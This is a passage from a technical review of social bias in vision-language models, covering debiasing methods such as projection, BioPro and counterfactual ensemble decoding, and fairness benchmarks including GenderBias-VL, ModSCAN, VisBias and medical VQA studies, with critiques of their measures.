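These results do not show that the model treats people of different races more equally. Ratzlaff and colleagues compared text that mentions race with text that doesn't, so their direction represents race as a topic, not the difference between racial groups. A model could stop writing "Black" and still guess a lower-paid job for a Black person.

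The team extended the method to Llama-3.2 in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (2024), with less consistent results. On one set of synthetic images, GPT-4o counted 235 mentions of race per 1,000 LLaVA responses before projection and 46 after. But for Llama on photographs from the FACET dataset, whether projection helped depends on the measure. GPT-4o's count of gender mentions rose from 2,169 to 2,800, while the count of word pairs fell from 329 to 120.

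Projection also made LLaVA correctly name the person's occupation 30% less often in the synthetic images used to test the race direction. A second version of the method, which calculates a new direction for each image and needs no extra data, had much less effect on how it described occupations but also removed fewer mentions of protected attributes.

#### Keeping gender when it is visible

A caption should be able to include the word "woman" when the picture clearly shows one. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies projection only when a person's gender is unclear. It uses 5,000 counterfactual image pairs to find the main directions along which the male and female versions differ. If a new image's vector extends far along the first of these directions, BioPro treats gender as visible and leaves the vector unchanged. Otherwise, it projects out the gender directions.

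They tested BioPro on COCO captions written by LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | Gendered words when gender is unclear | Gendered words when gender is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| Instruction not to guess gender | 21.8% | 61.8% |
| Projection on every image | 20.3% | 61.9% |
| BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% |

BioPro kept more of the legitimate mentions than the other two methods, but the rate of these mentions still fell by over 11 points. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a linear projection may not fully separate gender from useful features.

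The BioPro paper does not test VQA, and BioPro's rule is a poor fit for the task because it depends on how clearly the image shows gender, not on the question. If a photograph clearly shows a woman in scrubs and the question is "What is this person's job?", BioPro leaves her gender in the vector, so the model can still use it to answer "nurse".

A related method in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) calculates one average direction from the activations that produce fair answers and another from those that produce biased answers. It then moves the model's activations towards the fair direction and away from the biased one.

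### Combining predictions for different groups

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method (CED) that keeps the attribute and aims to balance its influence. CED estimates what the model would predict if the person belonged to another group, then combines that prediction with the original one.

1. **Learn the directions.** The researchers take 1,000 images per group from FairFace and two other datasets. At each layer that processes the image, they train a linear classifier to tell two groups apart. The classifier's weights give the attribute direction d for that layer.
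2. **Steer to the other group.** CED moves the image's vector h along this direction:

   ĥ = h − α × P × σ × d

P is the output of the last layer's classifier, which determines which way to move, σ is the typical spread of values at the layer, and α sets the strength. For race, with four groups, CED creates three steered versions. It then converts the language model's middle and later layers into next-word probabilities, once for the original image and once for the steered version, and selects the layer where the two sets of probabilities differ most. At that layer, CED takes a weighted average of the two scores for each word, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. It discards any word whose original probability is less than a tenth of the highest, then chooses the next word from the rest.

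Steps 3 and 4 repeat for every word of the answer.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in an office, and the model gives "legal secretary" a probability of 0.8 and "lawyer" 0.2. After steering towards "man", the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging the scores with equal weights gives "legal secretary" √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.57 and "lawyer" √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.35, or 0.62 and 0.38 after rescaling. If steering were perfect, the original and steered predictions would swap for a photograph that was identical except that it showed a man, and the equally weighted average would stay the same. The combined probabilities would therefore satisfy counterfactual invariance.

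Averaging would be a problem for "Is this a man or a woman?" because it would give both answers a probability of 0.5. The rule about unlikely words helps because, if the original probabilities are 0.95 for "woman" and 0.05 for "man", CED discards "man" and keeps the correct answer. But the same rule also keeps a stereotyped answer if the model is equally confident in it.

The weights in step 4 seem to matter little. With the default settings, each weight must lie between 0.41 and 0.59, and making the weights 16 times more sensitive to uncertainty changed LLaVA-1.5's bias score by only 0.13 points.

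#### Results on GenderBias-VL

GenderBias-VL uses synthetic counterfactual image pairs and asks the model to choose between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary. A higher bias score means that changing the person's gender has more effect on the choice. Xiao and colleagues compared CED with projection, two prompting methods, and Self-Debias on the benchmark's ten most biased occupation pairs. Self-Debias compares the model's ordinary predictions with those it makes when a prompt deliberately increases bias.

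| Method | LLaVA-1.5 bias | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Qwen3-VL bias | Qwen3-VL accuracy | InternVL2 bias | InternVL2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.24 | 68.53 | 15.70 | 77.65 | 16.21 | 76.10 |
| Projection | 22.38 | 68.67 | 15.45 | 76.65 | 16.04 | 75.86 |
| Request to remove bias from the answer | 24.37 | 68.59 | 13.84 | 76.81 | 18.88 | 75.68 |
| Explain possible bias before answering | 13.61 | 62.05 | 7.37 | 69.87 | 14.20 | 75.73 |
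| Self-Debias | 23.33 | 69.08 | 14.82 | 74.43 | 13.57 | 75.20 |
| CED | 7.90 | 68.89 | 4.10 | 75.99 | 9.12 | 78.82 |

CED reduced bias by an average of 61% and lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by less than two points. Projection barely changed any of the models. One possible reason is that other features still reveal gender, as in the two-dimensional example. Xiao and colleagues also point out that bias in a model's internal vectors does not always match bias in its answers.

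The explanation prompt was the most effective alternative for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, but it lowered their accuracy by 6 to 8 points. For one image of a legal secretary, for example, the original model gave the correct occupation a probability of 94% for one gender and 77% for the other. The explanation prompt lowered these to 16% and 6%, which narrowed the gap, but the model now rejected the right answer for both genders. With CED, the probabilities were 76% and 82%.

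On LLaVA-1.5, steering and combining predictions account for about 12 of the 15 points of bias that CED removes. The other 3 or so come from finding the right layer, since bias was 11.09 when Xiao and colleagues combined the predictions at the final layer instead.

#### Other tests and the choice of steering strength

CED also did best on race. ModSCAN tests which face a model matches to a word, given photographs of people from four racial groups. For "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5 chose a Black person 39% of the time and a white person 12%. With CED, these figures were 29% and 25%. CED reduced the bias score by an average of 48% across three models and three question types. It also reduced the difference in stereotyped words by 38% on VisBias, which compares free-text descriptions of men and women.

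General ability changed only slightly. On MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 62.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 83.9% to 81.7% for Qwen3-VL, and from 82.6% to 82.4% for InternVL2. On a 150-question part of MMMU, a test with college-level questions, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, a gain of only five correct answers. Neither test focuses on questions about people's gender, where CED is most likely to cause errors.

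Xiao and colleagues chose the steering strength α using a tenth of each bias benchmark and reported results on the rest. The test questions were therefore separate, but α was still tuned to each benchmark's style of question. Someone using the model for varied questions would have to pick a single value without a matching benchmark to tune it on. The risk of picking a poor value seems modest for GenderBias-VL, because CED beat every alternative on LLaVA-1.5 at all five strengths tested. The best strength was 3, and bias was higher at both 1 and 9.

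CED increased the time LLaVA-1.5 took to generate 128 tokens from 5.5 to 7.8 seconds. It also needs access to a model's internal vectors, so outside users cannot apply it to closed models.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and prompting

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, compared methods that change the language model's parameters with methods that change only its input. They first audited 22 open LVLMs with the questions about occupations, traits and skills that An and colleagues later reused. They excluded pictures that gave clues to a person's job and let the models answer "unsure" as well as "yes" or "no".

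The models linked men more strongly to "moody", "arrogant", leadership and working under pressure, but linked women to more of the skills overall. Their occupational associations mostly followed the US labour market, and were strongest in some of the most capable models. Three of the InternVL2 models gave significantly different probabilities of "yes" for men and women on over 80% of the occupations.

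To reduce this bias, the researchers trained models to minimise

L = |P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|

They did this with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters in the language model's layers; LoRA, which trains small added matrices; and prompt tuning, which adds 20 trainable vectors to the prompt. They also used the loss to look for parts of the network to prune that affected bias but not general performance. Finally, they tried written instructions not to judge people by their appearance.

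The table shows averages for five models. The bias columns give the share of questions with a significant gender difference. These questions used traits, skills and occupations that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 48% | 56% | 60% |
| Written instruction | 80% | 40% | 41% | 53% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | 24% |
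| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | 38% |
| Pruning 50% | 42% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | 45% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | 54% |

Prompt tuning removed the most bias but also much of the models' general ability. Girrbach and colleagues recommend LoRA for cautious debiasing and full fine-tuning where reducing bias matters more. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the significant differences for skills and occupations in InternVL2-8B, but increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five models.

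The loss function may explain some of these problems, because it doesn't compare men with women. The loss is lowest when a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, even though the best answer to "Is this person arrogant?" is usually "unsure". A model that gives "unsure" a probability of 1 gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0, so its loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as for a confident "yes". The researchers chose this loss because the models rarely gave "unsure" a high probability to begin with. Their results show that fine-tuning can reduce group differences, but a model could achieve this by guessing at random for everyone.

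An and colleagues report that their changes to the image encoder gave a better trade-off between bias and general ability than these methods did.

### Reasoning before answering

Prompting can be used even on closed models. *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answering simpler questions about an image first would make a model fairer. The study used 5,481 FACET photographs, each showing one person, and 13 occupations or activities with large gender differences.

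#### The baseline depends on the question format

Wu and colleagues asked the model about each photograph in two ways. They used a direct prompt to ask for the best label from a list of 52, and a single-choice prompt to ask about the correct label, for example, "Is there a nurse in the image?" They measured recall, the share of people of each type whom the model recognised.

With the direct prompt, GPT-4o recognised 71.2% of the men and 73.9% of the women. With the single-choice prompt, it recognised 80.6% of the men but only 69.7% of the women. The gender gap therefore grew, but the skin-tone gap shrank from 12.9 points in favour of lighter-skinned people with the direct prompt to 1.1 points with the single-choice prompt. All nine LVLMs had a gap of at least 11 points in favour of lighter skin with the direct prompt.

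The overall figures also don't show that the direction of the gender gap varies by occupation. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o recognised male guitarists 17 points more often than female guitarists, and female nurses 34 points more often than male nurses.

#### What the reasoning prompts changed

In the method's first stage, GPT-4o writes sub-questions about the image, and the model under test answers them. In the second, the model receives the image and the original question again, along with its answers. The table shows recall with the single-choice prompt before and after adding this step.

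| Model | Men | Women | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.6 → 87.3 | 69.7 → 80.1 | 10.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 → 84.1 | 77.5 → 79.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 82.2 → 95.5 | 74.1 → 93.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| ShareGPT4V 13B | 77.7 → 84.9 | 70.9 → 84.3 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 91.8 → 87.1 | 89.9 → 83.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| MiniCPM-V | 85.6 → 89.3 | 83.3 → 85.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

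The gap narrowed in seven of the nine models and widened in ShareGPT4V 7B and MiniCPM-V, although the two increases are small enough to be due to chance.

This is weaker evidence of fairer reasoning than it appears. The single-choice prompt always named the correct label, so the right answer was always "yes" and recall was the share of "yes" answers. A model that always said "yes" would have perfect recall and no gap. The sub-questions made several models say "yes" more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, changed 326 of its 798 "unknown" answers to "yes". Wu and colleagues would need to include wrong labels, such as asking whether a female doctor is a nurse, to show that the models got better at recognising people and not just more likely to say "yes".

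### Whether gendered examples affect VQA

A prompt can also include worked examples, which affect a model's answers without changing its parameters. Xiang and colleagues compared how such examples affect different tasks. They gave LVLMs up to eight examples showing only men, only women, equal numbers of each, or a random selection. They repeated each test with five different sets of examples.

Six models wrote captions and chose between "his" and "her", and three of them also answered visual questions. The VQA examples kept their gendered words but the test questions did not, so any effect could come only from the examples and the new image. A language model graded the answers.

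#### Large effects on pronouns, small effects on captions

Examples of one gender mainly increased errors on the other. For pronouns in pictures of two people, Qwen-VL's error rate for women was 85.5% after eight examples of men, but 9.7% after eight examples of women. In COCO captions, the largest such difference was in Phi-3.5-vision, whose error rate for women was 2.25% after examples of men and 0.79% after examples of women.

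In VQA, the error rates for men and women rose and fell together. The choice of examples changed the gap between them by at most 1.82 points, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. Xiang and colleagues conclude that gendered examples affect bias only when the output contains gendered language.

That explanation fits the results, but the tasks also differ in what a model can copy from the examples. When every pronoun example shows a man, every example answer is "his", so a model that repeats the most common answer makes errors for women. The VQA examples have varied answers, such as objects or colours, and the design does not tie any particular answer to men or women, so the model may have had no stereotype to copy.

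The VQA test also measures accuracy gaps rather than answer disparity. A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still make stereotyped errors about both, as in the earlier example of doctors and nurses. The results therefore don't rule out an effect on questions about jobs or personality.

#### What this means for transferring methods

A method that reduces gender errors in captions may have little effect on VQA, where most answers contain no gendered words. One example is Xiang and colleagues' proposal to replace the photographs in the caption examples with synthetic images. They found slightly smaller gender gaps in three of the four models tested, but did not try the method on VQA, where there was no comparable shift to correct.

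Balancing the examples by gender is also unlikely to help much with ordinary visual questions, since even using examples of only one gender barely changed the gap. Balancing could matter more if the examples contained stereotypes. Researchers could test this by showing a model only female nurses and male doctors, then asking about the jobs of new people. They could repeat the test with the jobs swapped in the examples and see whether the answers changed.

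## How question-answering benchmarks measure group differences

Xiang and colleagues' VQA test compared accuracy for men and women, so it could have missed a model that was equally accurate for both but called female doctors nurses. Other benchmarks can detect such errors because they use different images, questions and scores.

### The parts of a benchmark

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual structure. Researchers collect images of people with group labels and put the same questions to a model about each group. For each question q, they calculate a disparity S(q) between the groups' answers, then combine the results, for example by averaging:

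overall bias = average of S(q) over all questions

The choice of images determines what else differs between the groups. Ordinary photographs resemble what users submit, while edited or generated pairs keep more of the clothing and background the same.

A benchmark's questions may have a correct answer that the image shows, or they may ask for something no image could settle, such as which of two strangers is more intelligent. Only the first kind can be used to measure accuracy. Benchmarks also differ in answer format, and multiple-choice answers are easier to count than free descriptions.

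Using absolute values in the score stops opposite biases from cancelling out, but it also makes chance variation look like bias. A model that chose at random between a man and a woman 100 times would, on average, miss an even split by about 4 percentage points.

### Known answers: GenderBias-VL

The questions in GenderBias-VL, one of the benchmarks used to test CED, have correct answers. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, built it in four steps:

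1. ChatGPT wrote five image descriptions for each combination of gender and occupation, using 248 occupations from US labour statistics.
2. An image generator produced 100 pictures for each combination, and an image editor changed the person's gender in each picture.
3. Automatic filters removed pictures that did not show exactly one person, or in which CLIP did not recognise the intended gender.
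4. The researchers paired mostly male occupations with mostly female ones that CLIP rated as similar, such as chief executive and executive secretary.

The benchmark contains 34,581 pairs of questions, covering 486 occupation pairs. For a picture of a lawyer, for example, the model must choose between "lawyer" and "legal secretary". In the main version, the two questions in a pair differ in both the picture and the gendered word. In a second version, the question says "person", so only the picture changes. In a third, grey covers the person in the picture, so only the word changes.

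For a mostly male occupation m and a mostly female occupation f, the score is

bias(m) = average of P(m | man) − P(m | woman), over images of m

bias(f) = average of P(f | man) − P(f | woman), over images of f

B = ½ × (bias(m) − bias(f))

In the earlier example of doctors and nurses, the model recognised all of the male doctors and 40% of the female ones, so bias(doctor) is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. It recognised 40% of the male nurses and all of the female ones, so bias(nurse) is −0.6. B is therefore 0.6, which matches the answer disparity of 60 points, even though accuracy was the same for both genders. But B can miss differences that an accuracy gap would show. If a model were 20 points more accurate for men in both occupations, the two terms would cancel and B would be zero.

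The overall bias is the average absolute value of B across the occupation pairs. The table shows the overall bias, in percentage points, for six of the 15 open models tested. The last column shows how much accuracy changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two options.

| Model | Overall bias | Accuracy | Change when options swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.2 | 49.6% | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.9 | 52.2% | 95.7 |
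| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.9 | 59.1% | 81.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 4.1 | 77.5% | 14.1 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 6.3 | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| RLHF-V | 7.0 | 72.3% | 15.1 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that more powerful models are more biased, and call this trend "likely inevitable" because real-world text contains social biases. Judging by the last column, LLaVA-1.5 7B must have chosen the option in the same position almost every time, whatever the picture showed. This left it little opportunity to show gender bias, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the trend. The trend also has an exception, since InstructBLIP was more accurate than RLHF-V and less biased.

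Averages hide large differences between occupations. The highest score was 37.3 points, for InternLM-XComposer2 on the pair of dent
ists and dental hygienists. Across occupations, the models' biases had an average correlation of 0.68 with the gender balance of the US workforce.

The benchmark also provides evidence on whether bias in a shared encoder carries over to the models built on it. The researchers gave the same questions to the CLIP-type encoders inside several LVLMs. The encoders were more biased than the LVLMs, but the correlation between each encoder's bias and its LVLM's bias across occupation pairs averaged only 0.26. The correlation was 0.52 for InternLM-XComposer2 and zero for LLaVA-1.5 7B, as one would expect if the LLaVA model mostly answered by position.

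### Forced choices: ModSCAN

In *ModSCAN*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked questions with no correct answer. They placed two cropped photographs of faces side by side and told the model to locate, for example, the nurse. The faces came from UTKFace, a set of photographs labelled by age, gender and race. In 2,604 pairs the two people had the same age and race but different genders, and in 7,378 pairs they had the same age and gender but different races.

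The researchers used ten occupations, ten descriptions such as "terrorist" and "attractive person", and 14 traits such as loving books or owning a luxury car. If p(g, c) is the share of choices that went to group g for concept c, and n is the number of groups, the score is

bias = (valid answers / questions) × average of |p(g, c) − 1/n| over all groups and concepts

Suppose a model chooses the woman as the nurse in 90% of pairs and the man as the pilot in 70%. The distances from an even split are 0.4 and 0.2, so the bias score, their average, is 0.3. If the model answers only half the questions, the score falls to 0.15, because the formula counts a non-answer as unbiased.

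For occupations, the gender scores were 0.33 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.36 for MiniGPT-v2 and 0.38 for CogVLM. On average, the models therefore assigned each occupation to the same gender in 83 to 88% of pairs. The gender assigned more often matched the US workforce for about nine of the ten occupations.

The racial scores for occupations are much lower, at 0.10 to 0.13, but so is the highest possible score. Suppose a model always chooses race A over B, C and D, race B over C and D, and race C over D, and each pairing is equally common. A is chosen in three of the six pairings, B in two, C in one and D in none. Their shares are 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, which differ from 0.25 by an average of 0.17. That is the maximum score for race, while the maximum for gender is 0.5. LLaVA-1.5 reached about two thirds of the maximum for both.

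In a second task, Jiang and colleagues showed the model scenes without people and had it choose "male" or "female" to complete a sentence about, for example, a car's owner. CogVLM chose "male" more often than "female" by 93 points for a luxury car and by 96 points for a dilapidated one, so it seems to have linked men with cars in general, not with wealth. Its bias score fell from 0.23 to 0.05 when the researchers replaced the scenes with a blank image, which shows that it did not simply choose "male" regardless of the image.

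The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. When Xiao and colleagues tested CED in 2026, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.055 for race and occupation on ModSCAN before debiasing, about half the score Jiang and colleagues had found. One difference between the studies is that Jiang and colleagues extracted "left" or "right" from the generated text, while Xiao and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

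On GenderBias-VL, LLaVA-1.5's later score was higher. It averaged 23.2 points on the ten most biased occupation pairs, but in the original tests neither size of the model had exceeded 18.6 points on any pair. The choice of pairs therefore can't explain the whole increase.

### Free description: VisBias

For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 web photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Each model wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph, or 11,200 per model. The researchers compared the descriptions in three ways.

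The first analysis identified words that were significantly more common in descriptions of one group than in those of a reference group. Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-1.6 used "doctor" more often for men, while LLaVA-1.6 and the image generator Midjourney used "nurse" or "nurses" more often for women. The photographs include equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses, so an imbalance in who was pictured doesn't explain these differences. Other differences probably reflect the particular photographs. For example, several models used "laptop" and "statue" more often for Asian people.

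Second, they used a word list that rates how positive or negative a text is. GPT-4o's descriptions scored 20.7 for positive sentiment when the person was a woman and 23.1 when the person was a man. Gemini's descriptions were more positive for women, at 17.7 compared with 16.1 for men. More positive language is not always fairer, since "attractive" is positive but may be out of place in a description of a chief executive.

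Third, they counted words from a published list of stereotypes about each group. Gemini's descriptions contained 17.35 stereotyped words per 1,000 for women and 9.95 for men. But the first figure is based on words stereotypical of women and the second on words stereotypical of men, so the rate for women could be higher just because their list is longer or contains more common words. Counting words from both lists in both sets of descriptions would be a better test.

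### Related benchmarks

Three other benchmarks use similar designs. PAIRS contains parallel images in which race and gender vary while the scene stays similar. SocialCounterfactuals applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It was originally built to test retrieval in CLIP models, but researchers later used it to study text written by LVLMs. SB-Bench questions show several people and ask which of them fits a description.

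| Benchmark | Images | Attributes | Answer format | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenderBias-VL | Synthetic counterfactual pairs | Gender | One of two occupations | Probability of each occupation |
| ModSCAN | Pairs of real faces, and synthetic scenes without people | Gender, race | One of two faces, or a group word | Share of choices for each group |
| VisBias | 700 web photographs | Gender, race | Description, with other tasks | Word frequency and sentiment |
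| PAIRS | Synthetic parallel scenes | Gender, race | One of two labels, or a story | Answers and vocabulary |
| SocialCounterfactuals | 171,000 synthetic image-text pairs | Combinations such as race and gender | Retrieval, later free text | Retrieval results, later toxic and competence-related words |
| SB-Bench | Images of several people | Social group | One of the people shown | Who the model chooses |

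Xiao and colleagues criticise PAIRS for its small size, citing its 40 images of ten ambiguous work scenes. SocialCounterfactuals avoids that problem but, like PAIRS and GenderBias-VL, depends on an image generator that may be biased. Many newer models also refuse to answer questions like those in PAIRS, ModSCAN and SB-Bench.

### Changing only the face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the realism of photographs with the control of synthetic pairs. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer). An AI image editor changed the face in each photograph to produce ten versions, one for each combination of two genders and five racial groups (white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). The background, clothes and pose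 were meant to stay the same. This produced 480 images.

The average change was more than six times as large inside the face region as outside it. When GPT-4o labelled a subset of the images, it identified the intended gender every time and the intended race 97.9% of the time. About 12% of the images had a different facial expression from most versions of the same photograph.

The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B on three tasks but reported full results for only three or four models per task.

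#### Choosing between two faces

In the first task, Chen and colleagues showed the model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person appeared to earn more, which appeared more educated, or which it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each photograph had ten versions, which gave 45 pairs per photograph and 2,160 pairs per question. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and discarded the 19.2% of comparisons in which the model refused to choose or changed its choice.

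The table shows how often, on average, the favoured group in each pairing won. Random choices would give about 56%, because one group usually wins more often by chance.

| Model | Higher income | More educated | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

On questions about income, the models usually chose men over women and white people over Black people, and they chose almost every other group over Black women. On questions about directions, they preferred women. GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men as more educated, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed.

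#### Placing one person in a bracket

In the second task, the model received one image and chose one of six salary brackets or four levels of education. DeepSeek-VL2 gave the same option so often that its results are not very informative. The other four models placed men in higher salary brackets on average, and most placed white people above most other groups.

GPT-5 tended to choose men as more educated in direct comparisons but gave women higher levels of education when shown one person at a time. Llama also gave women higher levels, while Qwen gave men higher levels.

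These gender differences are uncertain. When Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs, the 95% interval for the average gender gap excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, compared with 11 of 12 in the first task. They also report Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far one group's distribution of answers differs from the overall distribution. Its intervals excluded zero in all eight cases, but this is weak evidence because the measure can't be negative and chance differences between groups also make it positive.

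The results also depended on the image-editing software. The researchers repeated this task with a second program on 12 of the photographs. The gender gap had the same direction with both programs in between half and all of the occupations, depending on the model and question.

#### Recommending a salary

The third task put the model in the role of a hiring manager. It received a job title, a short biography and one of the images, then recommended a salary in dollars. The researchers wrote or adapted 50 biographies per occupation, removed names and gendered pronouns, and combined each biography with all 80 images for that occupation, making 24,000 combinations in total.

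The differences varied by model and occupation and were largest for CEOs. In tests that pooled all the occupations, race had a significant effect on Llama's recommendations (p < 0.001) but not on GPT-5's (p = 0.055) or Gemini's (p = 0.47). The average difference between men and women was not significant for any model. Chen and colleagues note that pooling can hide real effects when they point in opposite directions for different jobs, or when a few recommended salaries are extremely high. In separate tests of the six occupations, race had a significant effect in all six for Llama, three for Gemini (cooks, nurses and teachers) and one for GPT-5 (doctors). The evidence that a face changed the recommended salary is strongest for Llama and weakest for GPT-5, whose single significant result could easily be due to chance.

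#### Why the disparities changed with the task

The measured difference between groups depends partly on the answer format. Suppose a model consistently estimates that a man earns $91,000 and a woman in the same scene earns $90,000. If it has to choose who earns more, it picks the man every time, a win rate of 100%. If it chooses an income bracket, both estimates fall between $80,000 and $100,000 and the difference disappears. If it gives a number, the gap is about 1%. Brackets can also exaggerate a difference, because estimates of $79,000 and $81,000 fall in different brackets.

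The tasks also gave the models different evidence. The two edited versions of a photograph in the comparison task differ almost only in the face, while the salary task includes a job title and biography that the model can also use to choose its answer.

The instructions may matter even more. In the first task, but not the other two, Chen and colleagues asked the model to estimate the snap judgements that people commonly make from someone's looks, including stereotyped ones. A model that followed this instruction would reproduce stereotypes it might not otherwise apply. The researchers tested other wordings of the first prompt and found little change, but these differed only in how they described the relation between the two pictures.

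The study therefore shows that a model's behavior on one kind of question poorly predicts its behavior on another, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the answer format. A cleaner test would use the same role and evidence in all three formats.

A similar problem affects a conclusion in VisBias. Huang and colleagues report modest bias on direct questions about people's income, education, politics and religion, and more bias in descriptions and form-filling. But they used a different measure for each task, so the amounts of bias are hard to compare, and they counted refusals as unbiased.

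### Medical questions, where errors are costly

Medical VQA avoids some of these difficulties because a scan usually has a correct diagnosis, but its errors matter more. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* cites earlier research in which chest X-ray classifiers systematically underdiagnosed Black patients, which could delay their treatment.

*CARES* (2024) compares the accuracy of medical LVLMs on questions about patients of different ages, sexes and races. The models generally did best for patients aged 40 to 60 and noticeably worse for elderly patients. The gap between men and women was smaller than the gaps by age or race. *CARES* attributes the age gap to uneven training data. This is plausible, but older patients may also have more conditions at once, which would make them harder to diagnose. *FMBench* (2024) has 30,000 medical questions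 labelled by race, gender, language and ethnicity.

A benchmark can rule out differences in difficulty by keeping each case the same and changing only the patient's description. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* did this with 286 diagnostic cases, each in eight combinations of race and sex. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 123,552 responses in total. The researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with basic prompts and none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of prompt.

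The researchers also conclude that Black patients were disproportionately affected, because this group accounted for four of the ten cases in which a racial group had significantly lower accuracy. This is weak evidence, because if the four groups were equally likely to be affected and the cases were independent, any given group would account for at least four of the ten about 22% of the time. A count of significant results also doesn't show how large the gaps were.

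Researchers disagree about whether to compare groups by accuracy. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) uses the largest accuracy gap between groups, partly because doctors and patients can easily understand it. But equal accuracy can hide different errors, as it did with the doctors and nurses, and in medicine some errors are much worse than others. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, including ten with glaucoma. A model misses all ten cases in the first group but makes no other errors there. In the second group, it finds all ten cases but wrongly diagnoses ten healthy people. The model is 90% accurate for both groups, but all the patients with glaucoma in the first group go untreated.

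*OphMAE* (2026) found a less extreme version of this in two models that diagnose disease from eye images but do not answer free-form questions. Accuracy was usually similar for men and women. For one disease, however, the share of positive diagnoses that were correct differed between the sexes by a factor of 2.44 in one model and 1.56 in the other.

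## Why fairness scores can mislead

Researchers can calculate an accuracy gap or an answer disparity correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about a model. One reason is that photographs of men and women differ in more than gender.

### When the images differ in more than gender

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Would this person be better suited to be a cook?" for 60% of pictures that show a kitchen and 20% of those that don't, regardless of the person's gender. If half of the women and a quarter of the men appear in kitchens, the model answers "yes" for 40% of the women (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20) and 30% of the men (0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20). The benchmark records a 10-point gender gap, although the person's gender did not affect the model's answers.

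Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested how much such differences matter in four sets of real photographs. COCO-gender uses the labels that Zhao and colleagues collected for COCO, PHASE uses the labelled part of Google Conceptual Captions, and FACET and MIAP come from other large image collections. They first trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from other features of the picture, using equal numbers of men and women. The classifiers were right 71 to 81% of the time when given a list of the detected objects, and 58 to 66% of the time when given the background with the person blacked out. Colour was about as informative as the background, but brightness was close to useless except in PHASE.

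They then altered these features and measured bias again. They masked 10, 20 or 30% of the objects, blurred the background, or shifted the colours or brightness. In a check of 200 strongly altered images, people still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

For six LVLMs with seven or eight billion parameters, the measure was

YGap = share of "yes" answers for men − share of "yes" answers for women

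The 81 questions covered personality, skills and occupations, like those Girrbach and colleagues used. The table shows some of the results, with YGap in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Alteration | YGap before | YGap after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | COCO-gender | Slight background blur | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | COCO-gender | Slight background blur | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
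| InternVL-2.5 | MIAP | 10% of objects masked | 0.83 | 0.42 | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL | FACET | 10% of objects masked | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |
| EAGLE | MIAP | Strong colour shift | 0.75 | 0.59 | 21% |
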